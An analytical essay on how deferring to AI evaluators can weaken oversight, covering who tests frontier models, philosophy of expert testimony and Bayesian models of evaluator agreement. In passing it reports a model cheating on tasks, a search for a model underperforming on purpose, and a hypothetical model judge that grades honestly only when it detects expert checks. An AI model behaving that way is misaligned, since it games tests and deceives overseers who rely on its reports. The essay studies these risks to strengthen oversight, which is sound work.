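# When deferring to trusted evaluators undermines oversight of AI systems

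## What AI evaluators do and who relies on them

AI evaluators test artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work. They typically give an AI model questions or tasks, score its output and write a judgement, for example that the model programs well or that it refuses to explain how to make a poison. The companies that train the most advanced models, known as frontier models, use these judgements to decide whether a model is fit to release. Governments have begun to write rules that rely on these judgements too.

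Most people who act on judgements about AI systems have never run a test. A minister, a bank's head of technology or a member of a developer's board reads what someone else found, and that person often relied on another report. An oversight pipeline is the sequence of tests, reports, reviews and decisions through which people judge whether an AI system is fit to train, use or release. How many errors a pipeline can catch depends on which steps involve examining the system itself rather than trusting someone else's account.

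### Who tests AI systems

An evaluator is any person, organisation or AI model that tests an AI system and reports on it. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, are usually the first to test them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a two-stage process in which an internal team at a member company measures what a model can do, then assesses the safeguards around it. Outside assessors can contribute to either stage, and the developer decides when and in how much depth.

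Some of those outsiders are specialist research groups. METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI model can complete without help, and Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their overseers. METR takes no pay for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. METR did twelve of the fifteen model evaluations on its list in partnership with a developer. The three it did alone were all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor, whatever the result, and some decline the money, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Contractors such as Booz Allen also test AI systems for clients. People in the industry told Curi (2026), in *Inside the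 scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the research community has always been small and close-knit. Staff move between developers and the groups that test their models.

Governments run their own tests. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an undated post from before February 2025, describes testing models before and after release, with a focus on misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the institute's American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. By November 2026 the American body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its staff were reporting informally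 to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). When an evaluator does not publish its research, the people who rely on it have little besides its reputation to judge it by.

AI models now do part of this work. A model judge is an AI model that grades, reviews or monitors the output of AI models. The UK institute uses model judges to grade answers to test questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used one to search the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 for signs that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose.

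### Who uses the results

The executives who decide whether to release a model rely on evaluators most directly. Regulators rely on them less directly, but their reliance is about to grow. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The federal government has so far preferred promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that calls for independent assessment but has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House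 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Customers, investors and insurers also rely on evaluators' judgements, usually indirectly. Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI observed in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other firms that deploy models they did not build. Journalists pass evaluators' findings on to the public. Evaluators use each other's results too, which makes it hard to count how many separate tests support a claim.

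### One claim from test to decision

Suppose an imaginary developer is about to release a model and claims that it "cannot give serious help with a dangerous task". In this example, the task is growing a dangerous virus, and the person who wants help is a novice. The figures are also imaginary.

Nobody can test the claim directly, because that would mean letting novices try to grow the virus. The developer's staff instead write 200 questions about the laboratory work and decide that a model that answers fewer than half of them correctly gives no serious help. The test measures only whether the model can answer the questions. The staff assume, without checking, that the questions are a good substitute for the work and that the model has shown its full ability, and either assumption could be wrong. The AI Security Institute wrote that evaluators need to validate such substitutes carefully with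 domain experts. It also listed ways users can get more out of a model than a simple test shows, including better prompts, extra training and software tools, and admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get close to a model's full ability.

A model judge then marks the answers against a rubric that two virologists wrote. The virologists mark 20 of the 200 answers themselves and agree with the model judge on 18. The developer's staff accept the other 180 grades, which the virologists have not checked. The tested model scores 34%. The UK institute also uses human experts' scores to calibrate its automatic graders, but it still advises against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Its alternative is to have experts probe the model by hand, which gives more insight but usually covers each scenario only once.

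The developer then reports a 34% score on a question set as "cannot give serious help". The test showed only that the model scored below the line on these questions with this much effort to draw out its abilities. OpenAI was more careful in a real case. It wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5's reasoning model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

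The imaginary developer's report is testimony, a spoken or written statement offered as true that others may believe because someone gave it. The executives who approve the release read its first page and check that 34 is less than 50. They accept the questions, the grades and the word "cannot" because their own safety team supplied them. This is deference, which means accepting a conclusion because of its source, without assessing the grounds for it.

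An outside evaluator now gets five days with the model. Its staff write 40 questions that the developer has never seen, and the model scores 30% on them. This is verification, which means checking a claim in a way that could show the source is wrong. A score of 80% would have given the evaluator reason to object. But five days is too short to train the model further on virology and see whether it improves, so the evaluator relies on the developer's statement that such training made little difference. The evaluator's published summary describes its findings as "consistent with the developer's assessment", so readers cannot tell which parts it tested and which it accepted from the developer.

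Real evaluations combine the evaluator's own findings with information from the developer, and METR is unusually open about this. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of its figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own account of its model, which reaches the public under METR's name.

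Last, a government official receives the developer's report and the evaluator's summary, checks that both exist and that they agree, and allows the release. A newspaper reports that independent testers confirmed the claim, and a hospital group that wants to buy the model files the article as evidence of safety. On extra training, the hospital group relied on the newspaper, the newspaper relied on the evaluator, and the evaluator relied on the developer. This is cascading deference, a chain in which each party accepts a claim because an earlier party did, so that one error reaches all of them. If the developer's engineers botched the training experiment, nobody later in the chain could notice.

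The official may also mistake the evaluator's summary for a safety certificate. The UK institute wrote that the science was too young for independent tests to provide confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It said its tests provide a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and independent evidence about companies' claims. Testing has advanced since then, but Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) still found no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra added that companies seldom make claims about risk in a form that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

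### Why some deference is unavoidable

The official in the example could not have redone the work. Even the UK institute's lightest round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including the time staff spend checking and writing up the results. In its deepest assessments, the testing alone can take several weeks. The institute considers studies that compare people working with and without a model's help too slow to run for every danger of concern.

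Skill and equipment also limit what evaluators can do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained the model toward dangerous uses to see how bad the worst case might be. Few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. Their recommendations led to changes in the experiment. The assessors checked OpenAI's reasoning and the evidence it showed them, but they relied on OpenAI to run the experiment itself.

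*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often can only query a model and read its output, without examining its internal workings. Their time can also be short. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brief, limited access makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous capability. Developers have reasons to limit access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or show attackers how to get around safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some developers are starting to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access close to an employee's.

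Secrecy also protects the tests. If an evaluator shows its questions to a developer, the developer may train a model to pass them, and if it publishes detailed questions about growing a virus, it may help someone who wants to do harm. People who can't see the tests therefore have to trust those who can. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept this and propose four "assurance levels" that tell readers how much an audit took on trust. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

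Deferring to evaluators can also be a better use of limited time. An official who spends a month repeating a sound test could have spent it investigating a danger that nobody has tested for.

### When a check adds nothing

Deference harms oversight when a step that looks like a check doesn't make errors any more likely to be caught. Deference alone is not evidence that a pipeline is faulty.

Suppose the imaginary developer's claim is false, and its own test has a 60% chance of revealing this and a 40% chance of missing it. If the outside evaluator and the regulator each run an equally good test, and the three tests fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss the error is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If the evaluator and the regulator only read the developer's report and agree with it, the chance stays at 40%. The file holds three approvals either way, so a hospital that sees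 only the approvals will be equally confident in both cases.

Evaluators can catch errors by running new tests or by reading critically. METR examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low, using the company's report and some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A reviewer who can reach and publish such a finding provides a check even without testing the model.

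Evaluators' freedom to publish is often limited. OpenAI's standard terms require assessors to submit their work for approval before publication. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR understood OpenAI's review to cover only confidentiality, and did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that was based on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that the public could rely on.

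## Philosophical arguments about when to take an expert's word

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether people need evidence that a source is reliable before they believe it. Reductionists think they do, because in their view the justification for believing testimony comes from more basic sources of knowledge, such as perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists think people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. An official with an evaluator's report has a similar choice between investigating the evaluator first and accepting its findings until something looks wrong.

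### Whether trust needs evidence

David Hume gave the classic argument for reductionism in *Of Miracles*. He thought people trust witnesses only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. Some kinds of report match the facts more often, so people should trust those kinds more. Hume also listed reasons for suspicion: witnesses may contradict each other, be few in number or of doubtful character, have a stake in what they say, or speak too hesitantly or too forcefully.

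The main objection is that hardly anyone has enough of this experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a hearer who relies on Bill to confirm what Alice said. Someone then has to vouch for Bill, and someone else for that person, so the chain either comes back to Alice or never ends. The hearer could avoid this by checking facts in person, but nobody has time to confirm enough history, medicine and biology to show that testimony in general is reliable. Similarly, few officials could personally confirm that AI evaluations are usually right.

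Reductionists reply, first, that people have more evidence than the objection implies. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggested that a young child mostly hears adults talk about things they can both see, such as a cat or a toy under the piano, and so learns early that speakers tend to know what they are talking about. The second reply is that a hearer needs evidence only about this speaker on this occasion, not about testimony in general. But a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel knows almost nothing about the stranger, and still seems right to believe the answer.

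Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, took the anti-reductionist side. He thought that humans naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of whom not to trust. The best-known modern version is Tyler Burge's 1993 Acceptance Principle, under which a person is entitled to accept any statement that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to.

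In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2016) reconstructs Burge's argument for the principle. An intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being made it, and rational beings have mostly true beliefs. Rational beings can also lie, but Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests, and that liars act against this function. A hearer who sees no sign of a special interest may therefore presume that the speaker is sincere. Graham replies that something can have a function without performing it reliably. The mechanism that makes rabbits flee from danger may give more false alarms than true ones and still keep enough rabbits alive. Likewise, reason could have the function of presenting the truth and often fail to do so.

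Critics also argue that the Acceptance Principle permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines a person who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The person has no reason either to doubt or to trust the notebook, and believing it seems irrational. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) similarly objects that Burge's view cannot adequately distinguish legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. Some anti-reductionists respond by also requiring the hearer to stay alert for signs of error.

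This dispute matters less for AI evaluations than for directions from strangers. A developer that reports that its own model is safe has an interest in being believed. Hume lists such an interest among the grounds for suspicion, and it also weakens the presumption of sincerity in Burge's argument. Goldman points out that a default right to believe each evaluator doesn't help when two of them contradict each other, because the reader cannot believe both. Reductionists and anti-reductionists should therefore agree that the reader of a safety report often needs evidence about its source.

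### How much a layperson can find out

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. Hardwig began with his own beliefs of this kind, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. An expert may believe a claim after a long inquiry that a layperson has not done and may lack the talent to do. The layperson cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. If relying on experts in this way were irrational, Hardwig argued, then the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

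Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, a view many philosophers dislike. He argued that people who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layperson may raise an objection, but only the expert and the expert's peers can judge whether it is a good one. If they reject it, the layperson should accept their verdict, even if the objection still seems good. Asking other experts about the first one does not restore the layperson's independence, because it only adds more people to rely on. In a later paper, Hardwig called this kind of trust "blind", though at one point he described it as only "at least partially" blind.

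Experts also defer to each other. Hardwig described a physics experiment from the early 1980s whose report had 99 authors. Physicists and technicians spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a United Nations commission publishes a statement about population trends in North, Central and South America. Each researcher knows about only one region, so no member believes the whole statement until they read it in the report. AI evaluators can also divide their work, with one person writing the questions, another checking the grades and a third drafting the summary. An official who interviews whoever signed the summary may not learn where its numbers came from.

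Hardwig allowed laypeople to reject an expert's view if the expert was biased, lying, covering for colleagues or refusing to admit a mistake. He thought these faults mattered more to laypeople than to other experts. Experts can test a biased colleague's arguments, but laypeople can only accept or reject them. By this reasoning, a minister needs to know who paid for an evaluation more than a rival laboratory's engineers do.

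Hardwig also claimed that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert believes. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this claim. He thinks it leads to paradoxes, which an account of how experts depend on each other can avoid. Almassi seems right. If a competent evaluator warns that a model is dangerous, someone who knew nothing about the model gains some evidence that it is. But Hardwig was right that the layperson's belief adds nothing to the expert's evidence, so an official who repeats the evaluator's warning does not strengthen the case for it.

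Goldman answers the charge of blindness by arguing that a novice who has no access to an expert's reasons may still have other reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, or better than a rival's. Hardwig had already accepted in 1985 that a layperson could have such reasons, so the two philosophers differ mainly over how good a layperson's reasons can be. Hardwig thought that a layperson's questions would expose only the more obvious quacks. Goldman was more hopeful, and described five kinds of evidence that a novice could use.

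### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

A novice can start with the experts' arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can assess it and exoteric if a novice can. In the imaginary virus evaluation described earlier, only a virologist can judge whether the 200 questions resemble real laboratory work, but anyone can see that the virologists checked only 20 of the 200 grades. In a debate, if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot judge the answers.

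Goldman warned that quick, smooth replies may only show good coaching. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack debating skill. Outsiders can use such exchanges as evidence about AI evaluators only when both sides publish their arguments. For example, they could read METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report and look for a reply, but could not see all the underlying material.

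Agreement among experts doesn't always give a novice more reason to believe them. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement gives a novice no further reason to believe the guru. Goldman uses probability to argue that another expert's agreement counts only if that expert was more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. For example, the second expert may have run a separate experiment, or searched the first expert's reasoning for flaws and found none.

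An outsider can easily count the evaluators that endorse a developer's claim, but can seldom tell how many of them tested it themselves. Levy adds that scientists rely on each other constantly and for good reasons, so only someone who knows a field well can tell healthy reliance from herd behaviour. Goldman noted that two experts can share assumptions without ever influencing each other, if both learned from the same person. Shared assumptions are especially likely in a field as small as AI evaluation.

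Ratings and credentials are the third kind of evidence. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A credential is no more reliable than those methods. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. Outsiders can look up where an evaluator's staff trained and which governments and developers work with it. This may help them judge a test of programming ability, because the methods are fairly well understood. It helps much less with tests of whether a model would try to undermine human control, because those methods remain unsettled. A developer's decision to hire an evaluator is also weak evidence of expertise, because the developer may value speed or discretion more than accuracy.

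Information about an expert's interests and biases is often the easiest for a novice to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the research sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of the research sponsored by drug companies. The gap gives readers a reason to check who funded a study, but it does not prove that any researcher was dishonest, since the companies may have chosen to fund the studies most likely to favour them.

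Outsiders can often find out who funds an AI evaluator, who gives it access to models and who approves its reports. An evaluator may be independent in one of these respects but not in others. METR, for example, refuses payment but still needs developers to give it access and sometimes permission to publish. A bias that the whole field shares is much harder to detect. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because they compete for funding. If most AI evaluators exaggerated what their tests could show, comparing them would not reveal it.

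Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence of all. A novice who can't judge a claim when an expert makes it may be able to check it later. In 2001 only specialists could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to tell whether it happens. People who can't repair an air conditioner can also tell whether it works after a technician has repaired it. An expert who is often right about questions with many possible answers is unlikely to be guessing.

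Outsiders can check some claims about AI models against later events. If an evaluator reports that a model cannot complete a certain programming task, and users complete it with the model a week after release, outsiders can count that as a mistake. But if the evaluator reports that a model cannot help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and no attack follows, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator was right. The model may have been able to help, but nobody tried or another safeguard stopped them. A false warning is just as hard to identify if the developer responds by adding safeguards. Outsiders can therefore build a track record of an evaluator's claims about everyday abilities, but hardly any for claims about rare disasters, where they need it most. Even a good record may mislead them if the evaluator earned it on older models that were easier to test.

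Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and that the criteria are useful, but thinks they only help people extend trust they already have. A minister who rightly trusts one evaluator can ask it which others are competent, but the same method will lead a minister who trusts the wrong adviser to the wrong evaluators, and that minister will feel equally well informed. Levy concludes that philosophers should stop looking for criteria to help people who do not know whom to trust, and should promote better trust instead. The objection is strong against agreement and credentials, which depend on other people's opinions, but weaker against evidence about interests. A minister can read a contract that lets a developer block publication and understand the problem without trusting anyone's view of AI.

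### When a reviewer notices something odd

Suppose a reviewer has good evidence that an evaluator is reliable, and then notices something odd in its report. Philosophers disagree about whether the reviewer's own reasons should still count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Linda Zagzebski's view, known as pre-emption, that an authority's testimony replaces a person's other reasons for or against a claim. Jennifer Lackey objects that this would justify people in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who told them that women are inherently inferior to men, because their own reasons for rejecting the claim would no longer count. Opponents of pre-emption treat an authority's word as a very strong reason, which a person should combine with any others they have.

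Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is too weak to help a novice grow a virus, and a reviewer is 90% confident that the report is right. While trying out the model, the reviewer sees it correct a subtle mistake in a laboratory procedure, and judges this four times as likely if the report is wrong as if it is right. If the reviewer weighs this observation, the odds that the report is right fall from 9:1 to 9:4, or about 69% confidence. A reviewer who accepts pre-emption stays at 90%, because the evaluator's conclusion has already replaced their own reasons for thinking the model dangerous.

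Staying at 90% has some merit, because the figure of four is the reviewer's guess, and a reviewer who is not a virologist may be impressed by an answer that any textbook contains. Hardwig argued that people in this position do worse when they rely on their own judgement. But a reviewer who knows this can use a smaller figure, perhaps only slightly above one. An unskilled reviewer who weighs evidence sensibly will usually stay close to the expert's view anyway. Pre-emption therefore protects reviewers from overconfidence, but it also makes them ignore the rare observation that ought to change their minds.

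A reviewer can spot some anomalies without expertise. If the report gives a score of 30% on 40 questions, the model must have answered 12 correctly, so an appendix that lists 19 correct answers shows that the evaluator made a mistake. A supporter of pre-emption can also take this seriously, because it bears on whether the evaluator deserves to be treated as an authority. Observations like the corrected procedure are the hard cases, because the reviewer sees no fault in the evaluator's work and only finds its conclusion surprising.

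A reviewer in an oversight pipeline also has to decide whether to tell anyone about an anomaly. If ten reviewers each notice a different small anomaly and set it aside out of respect for the evaluator, nobody will find out that there were ten. Reviewers can avoid this by passing the anomaly on to someone with the skill to assess it, even while they continue to accept the report. Hardwig's layperson is also free to raise objections, provided that experts decide what they are worth. Preferably, the expert who decides should not be the one who wrote the report, since Hardwig recognised that experts sometimes refuse to admit mistakes.

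### When the source takes it back

People can go on believing a claim after its source has retracted it. *Retraction and Testimonial Justification* distinguishes the speaker's responsibility for a claim from the hearer's justification for believing it. A speaker who says "I take it back" is no longer answerable for the truth of the claim, and need not say that it was false or give any explanation.

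The paper's main example is Zane, an environmental scientist who tells a newspaper that pollution from a paint factory killed the trout in a lake. A few years later, he applies for a job at the company that owns the factory and retracts the statement without denying it. His former colleague Athavi believed the statement and knows why he retracted it. She has as much reason to blame the factory as before, because Zane's career plans have nothing to do with what killed the trout.

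This is a problem for the philosophers Angus Ross and Richard Moran, who hold that a speaker gives hearers a reason to believe a claim by taking responsibility for it. On the paper's reading of their view, Athavi's justification consists in Zane's taking responsibility for the claim, so it should disappear when he retracts it. The example is convincing, but it depends on Athavi knowing Zane's motive. A reader who saw only the retraction would have to consider that Zane might have found a mistake in his measurements.

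How much readers should trust a withdrawn report depends on why the evaluator withdrew it. The findings are as credible as before if the report was withdrawn for revealing a developer's trade secrets, but if a software bug marked wrong answers as correct, the score is no longer evidence of anything. When the evaluator gives no explanation, readers have to guess, and they should normally become less confident, because evaluators often withdraw findings after discovering an error. Evaluators can prevent this guesswork by stating which findings they no longer believe and why.

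The software bug would also affect people who never read the report because, as Hardwig pointed out, a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. If that evidence failed, the newspaper and the hospital group in the earlier example would both lose their reason for the belief, even if the newspaper never printed a correction. A second evaluator that ran its own questions would still support the claim. The hospital's managers need to know where each supporting report came from to judge how much of their confidence is still justified.

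Philosophers disagree about whether the managers were justified before anyone found the bug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with Wilma, who believes her reliable friend Fred on the one occasion when he makes something up. Some philosophers think only facts about Wilma matter, so her belief is as justified as it would be if Fred had known what he was talking about. Others think Fred's fabrication undermines her justification. Both views are useful for oversight, because the managers may deserve no blame for trusting a good evaluator, and their decision to buy the model may still have had nothing to support it.

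Experts also change their minds, and we can usually learn more about the evidence from this than from a bare retraction. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, argues that an expert's change of mind should carry more weight than the testimony of an expert who held the same view all along, if the change seems to result from evidence and the expert shows no sign of bias. One likely case is the physicist Richard Muller, a former climate change sceptic who came to accept that humans were the main cause of warming. The astronomer Avi Loeb, who suggested, against the scientific consensus, that alien technology may have reached the solar system, is a harder case because an expert who risks ridicule may have unusually good evidence or may enjoy the attention.

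The same questions apply when an evaluator changes its verdict. Suppose an evaluator declares a model safe, then runs a longer test and declares it dangerous. If the evaluator publishes the test, readers have a reason to accept the new verdict, particularly if that verdict will damage its relationship with the developer. Readers have little reason to accept a change from "dangerous" to "safe" if the evaluator has just won a contract from the developer and has no new results to show.

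### Whether an AI model's output is testimony

Much of this debate is about human speakers, but evaluators now also rely on the output of AI models. When a model judge marks an answer wrong, its user could treat the mark as testimony, like a human examiner's opinion, or as an instrument reading, like the temperature on a thermometer. Which treatment is right depends on the theory of testimony.

The distinction would matter little to Hume, who held that people should trust witnesses to the extent that their reports have matched the facts. The same test works for thermometers and model judges. Burge's argument seems to support more trust in AI. As Graham explains it, intelligible statements are a sign of a rational source of any kind, whether human, Martian or "an intelligent blob". A fluent answer from an AI model might then deserve the same default trust as a stranger's directions. The weak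 point is the inference from intelligibility to sincerity. Developers train language models to produce intelligible text, and a model can do this whether or not its statements are true. Fluency is therefore poor evidence that a model is presenting the truth regardless of other interests.

Ross and Moran would ask who takes responsibility for the statement. If a human examiner gives a wrong mark, the student can complain, and the examiner has to defend the mark or withdraw it. A model judge can produce an apology, but it has no job or reputation to lose, and nobody can hold it accountable for its mistakes in the usual way. On this view, its output alone is not testimony. An evaluator that publishes the marks as its own findings does give testimony and becomes answerable for them.

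Whether people treat the output as testimony or as an instrument reading affects how much they check it before relying on it. The user of a new thermometer compares it with one known to be accurate before trusting it, and then trusts it only over the range tested. In the virus example, the virologists agreed with the model judge on 18 of 20 answers. Even if they picked those 20 at random, the result is compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 32%, at 95% confidence. A developer that thinks of the model judge as a colleague may find 18 out of 20 reassuring, while one that thinks of it as an instrument is more likely to ask for a larger sample, and for a new one whenever the questions change.

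But the comparison with instruments can also make people too trusting. A faulty thermometer does not become accurate because someone is checking it, whereas a model judge inclined to deceive its overseers might grade carefully when it recognised a check by experts, and carelessly or dishonestly the rest of the time. Comparing its grades with the virologists' would expose this only if the model could not tell which answers they would mark. People who rely on a model judge therefore need to calibrate it like an instrument and also ask, as Hume did of witnesses, whether it has an interest in what it reports. That question is especially pressing when a model grades the output of a copy of itself.

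Changes of mind are also hard to interpret. A model may reverse its answer when a user asks "are you sure?" By Bennington's standard, the reversal is informative only if evidence seems to have caused it, for example if the model points to a step in its calculation that the user can check. If the model would have reversed a correct answer just as readily, the user has learned nothing about which answer is right.

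## Mathematical models of agreement and of spreading error

Two evaluators who agree should usually convince people more than one does, but how much more depends on how the second one reached its verdict. We can calculate the difference exactly with probability theory if we know how often each evaluator errs and how often they err together. Economists have used similar reasoning to explain how a long line of sensible people can all repeat the same mistake.

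### When a second report adds evidence

Goldman used Bayes' rule to prove that the followers' agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word. The rule is a way to revise confidence in a claim given new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

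Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI system is safe, or odds of 4 to 1. An evaluator reports "safe" with probability 0.95 if the system is safe and 0.20 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so a "safe" report should raise the official's odds to 19 to 1, or a 95% chance that the system is safe.

A second evaluator then also reports "safe". Write H for the claim that the system is safe, X for the first report and Y for the second, and read the vertical bar as "given". The likelihood ratio for both reports together is

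P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H)

The probability of getting both reports is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The expression therefore equals

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand bracket is the 4.75 from the first report, which the official has already used. Only the right-hand bracket is new, and it exceeds 1 only if the second evaluator is more likely to agree with the first when the system is safe than when it is unsafe. If the two probabilities are equal, the bracket is 1 and the second report adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first.

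A non-discriminating reflector does not have to agree every time. An evaluator might endorse the 40% of another's reports that come out when it has staff free to write a statement. If staff availability is unrelated to whether the reports are right, the bracket is 0.4/0.4 = 1, and an endorsement still adds no evidence that a report is right.

An evaluator that copies half the time and otherwise runs its own test falls in between. It agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975 if the system is safe and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60 if the system is unsafe.

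| How the second evaluator works | Chance it agrees if the system is safe | Chance it agrees if the system is unsafe | Right-hand bracket | Confidence after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a separate test | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 98.9% |
| Copies half the time | 0.975 | 0.60 | 1.63 | 96.9% |
| Always copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.0% |

These percentages are close, but the official mainly cares about the chance that the system is unsafe, which is 1.1% after two separate tests and 5% after one test and a copy. An official who mistakes the copy for a second test will underestimate that chance by a factor of more than four.

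An evaluator that copies the first report half the time can contradict it only when it has run its own test, so its disagreement, unlike its agreement, deserves as much weight as that of an evaluator that never copies. An "unsafe" report from either would cut the official's confidence from 95% to 54%.

Evaluators can agree often without having copied each other. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, because both are usually right. Goldman's test is whether they still tend to agree once we fix the truth of the matter. Two evaluators are conditionally independent if their errors are unrelated in this sense. Unsafe systems that fool the first are then no more likely than other unsafe systems to fool the second, and the evaluators' false alarms about safe systems are equally unrelated.

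Readers seldom know whether this holds. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people are entitled to assume it until they have evidence against it, because they may treat factors they know nothing about as irrelevant. This default might be reasonable for strangers who witness the same accident, but it suits AI evaluators badly because readers often know that the evaluators got information from the same developer.

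The calculation also takes the error rates as given, although nobody has a long enough record to estimate them for rare disasters. And it assumes that the official sees every report. Suppose a developer hires three independent evaluators and shows the official only one favourable report. An unsafe system has a 49% chance of getting at least one "safe" verdict from the three, so the official should be about 89% confident that the system is safe. An official who does not know about the other two evaluators will wrongly be 95% confident.

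### Agreement without copying

Evaluators who use the same method can make the same mistake without communicating. Barnett imagines two methods for telling the sex of a chicken, one based on its head movements and the other on its strut. Each is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them correctly. Dawn uses the head movements and judges a chicken to be female, while millions of people use the strut and judge it to be male. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because everyone who correctly applies the strut method to this chicken gets the same answer, so additional people using it add no evidence.

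Barnett's general rule is that agreement adds nothing if people could have predicted it with certainty. Suppose ten evaluators run the same public question set on the same model, and the model gives the same answers each time. The tenth score may reassure readers that the other nine evaluators made no clerical errors, but it doesn't help them judge whether the questions are any good.

Barnett also shows that some dependent sources are better than independent ones. If two independent people are each right five times in six and both give the same yes-or-no answer, that answer is right about 96% of the time. Now suppose they are each still right five times in six, but their skills are complementary, so that on every question at least one of them is right. Then whenever they agree, they are right. Real evaluators will rarely complement each other so perfectly, but an official choosing a second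 evaluator may still do better with one that is strong where the first is weak than with one that is slightly more accurate overall.

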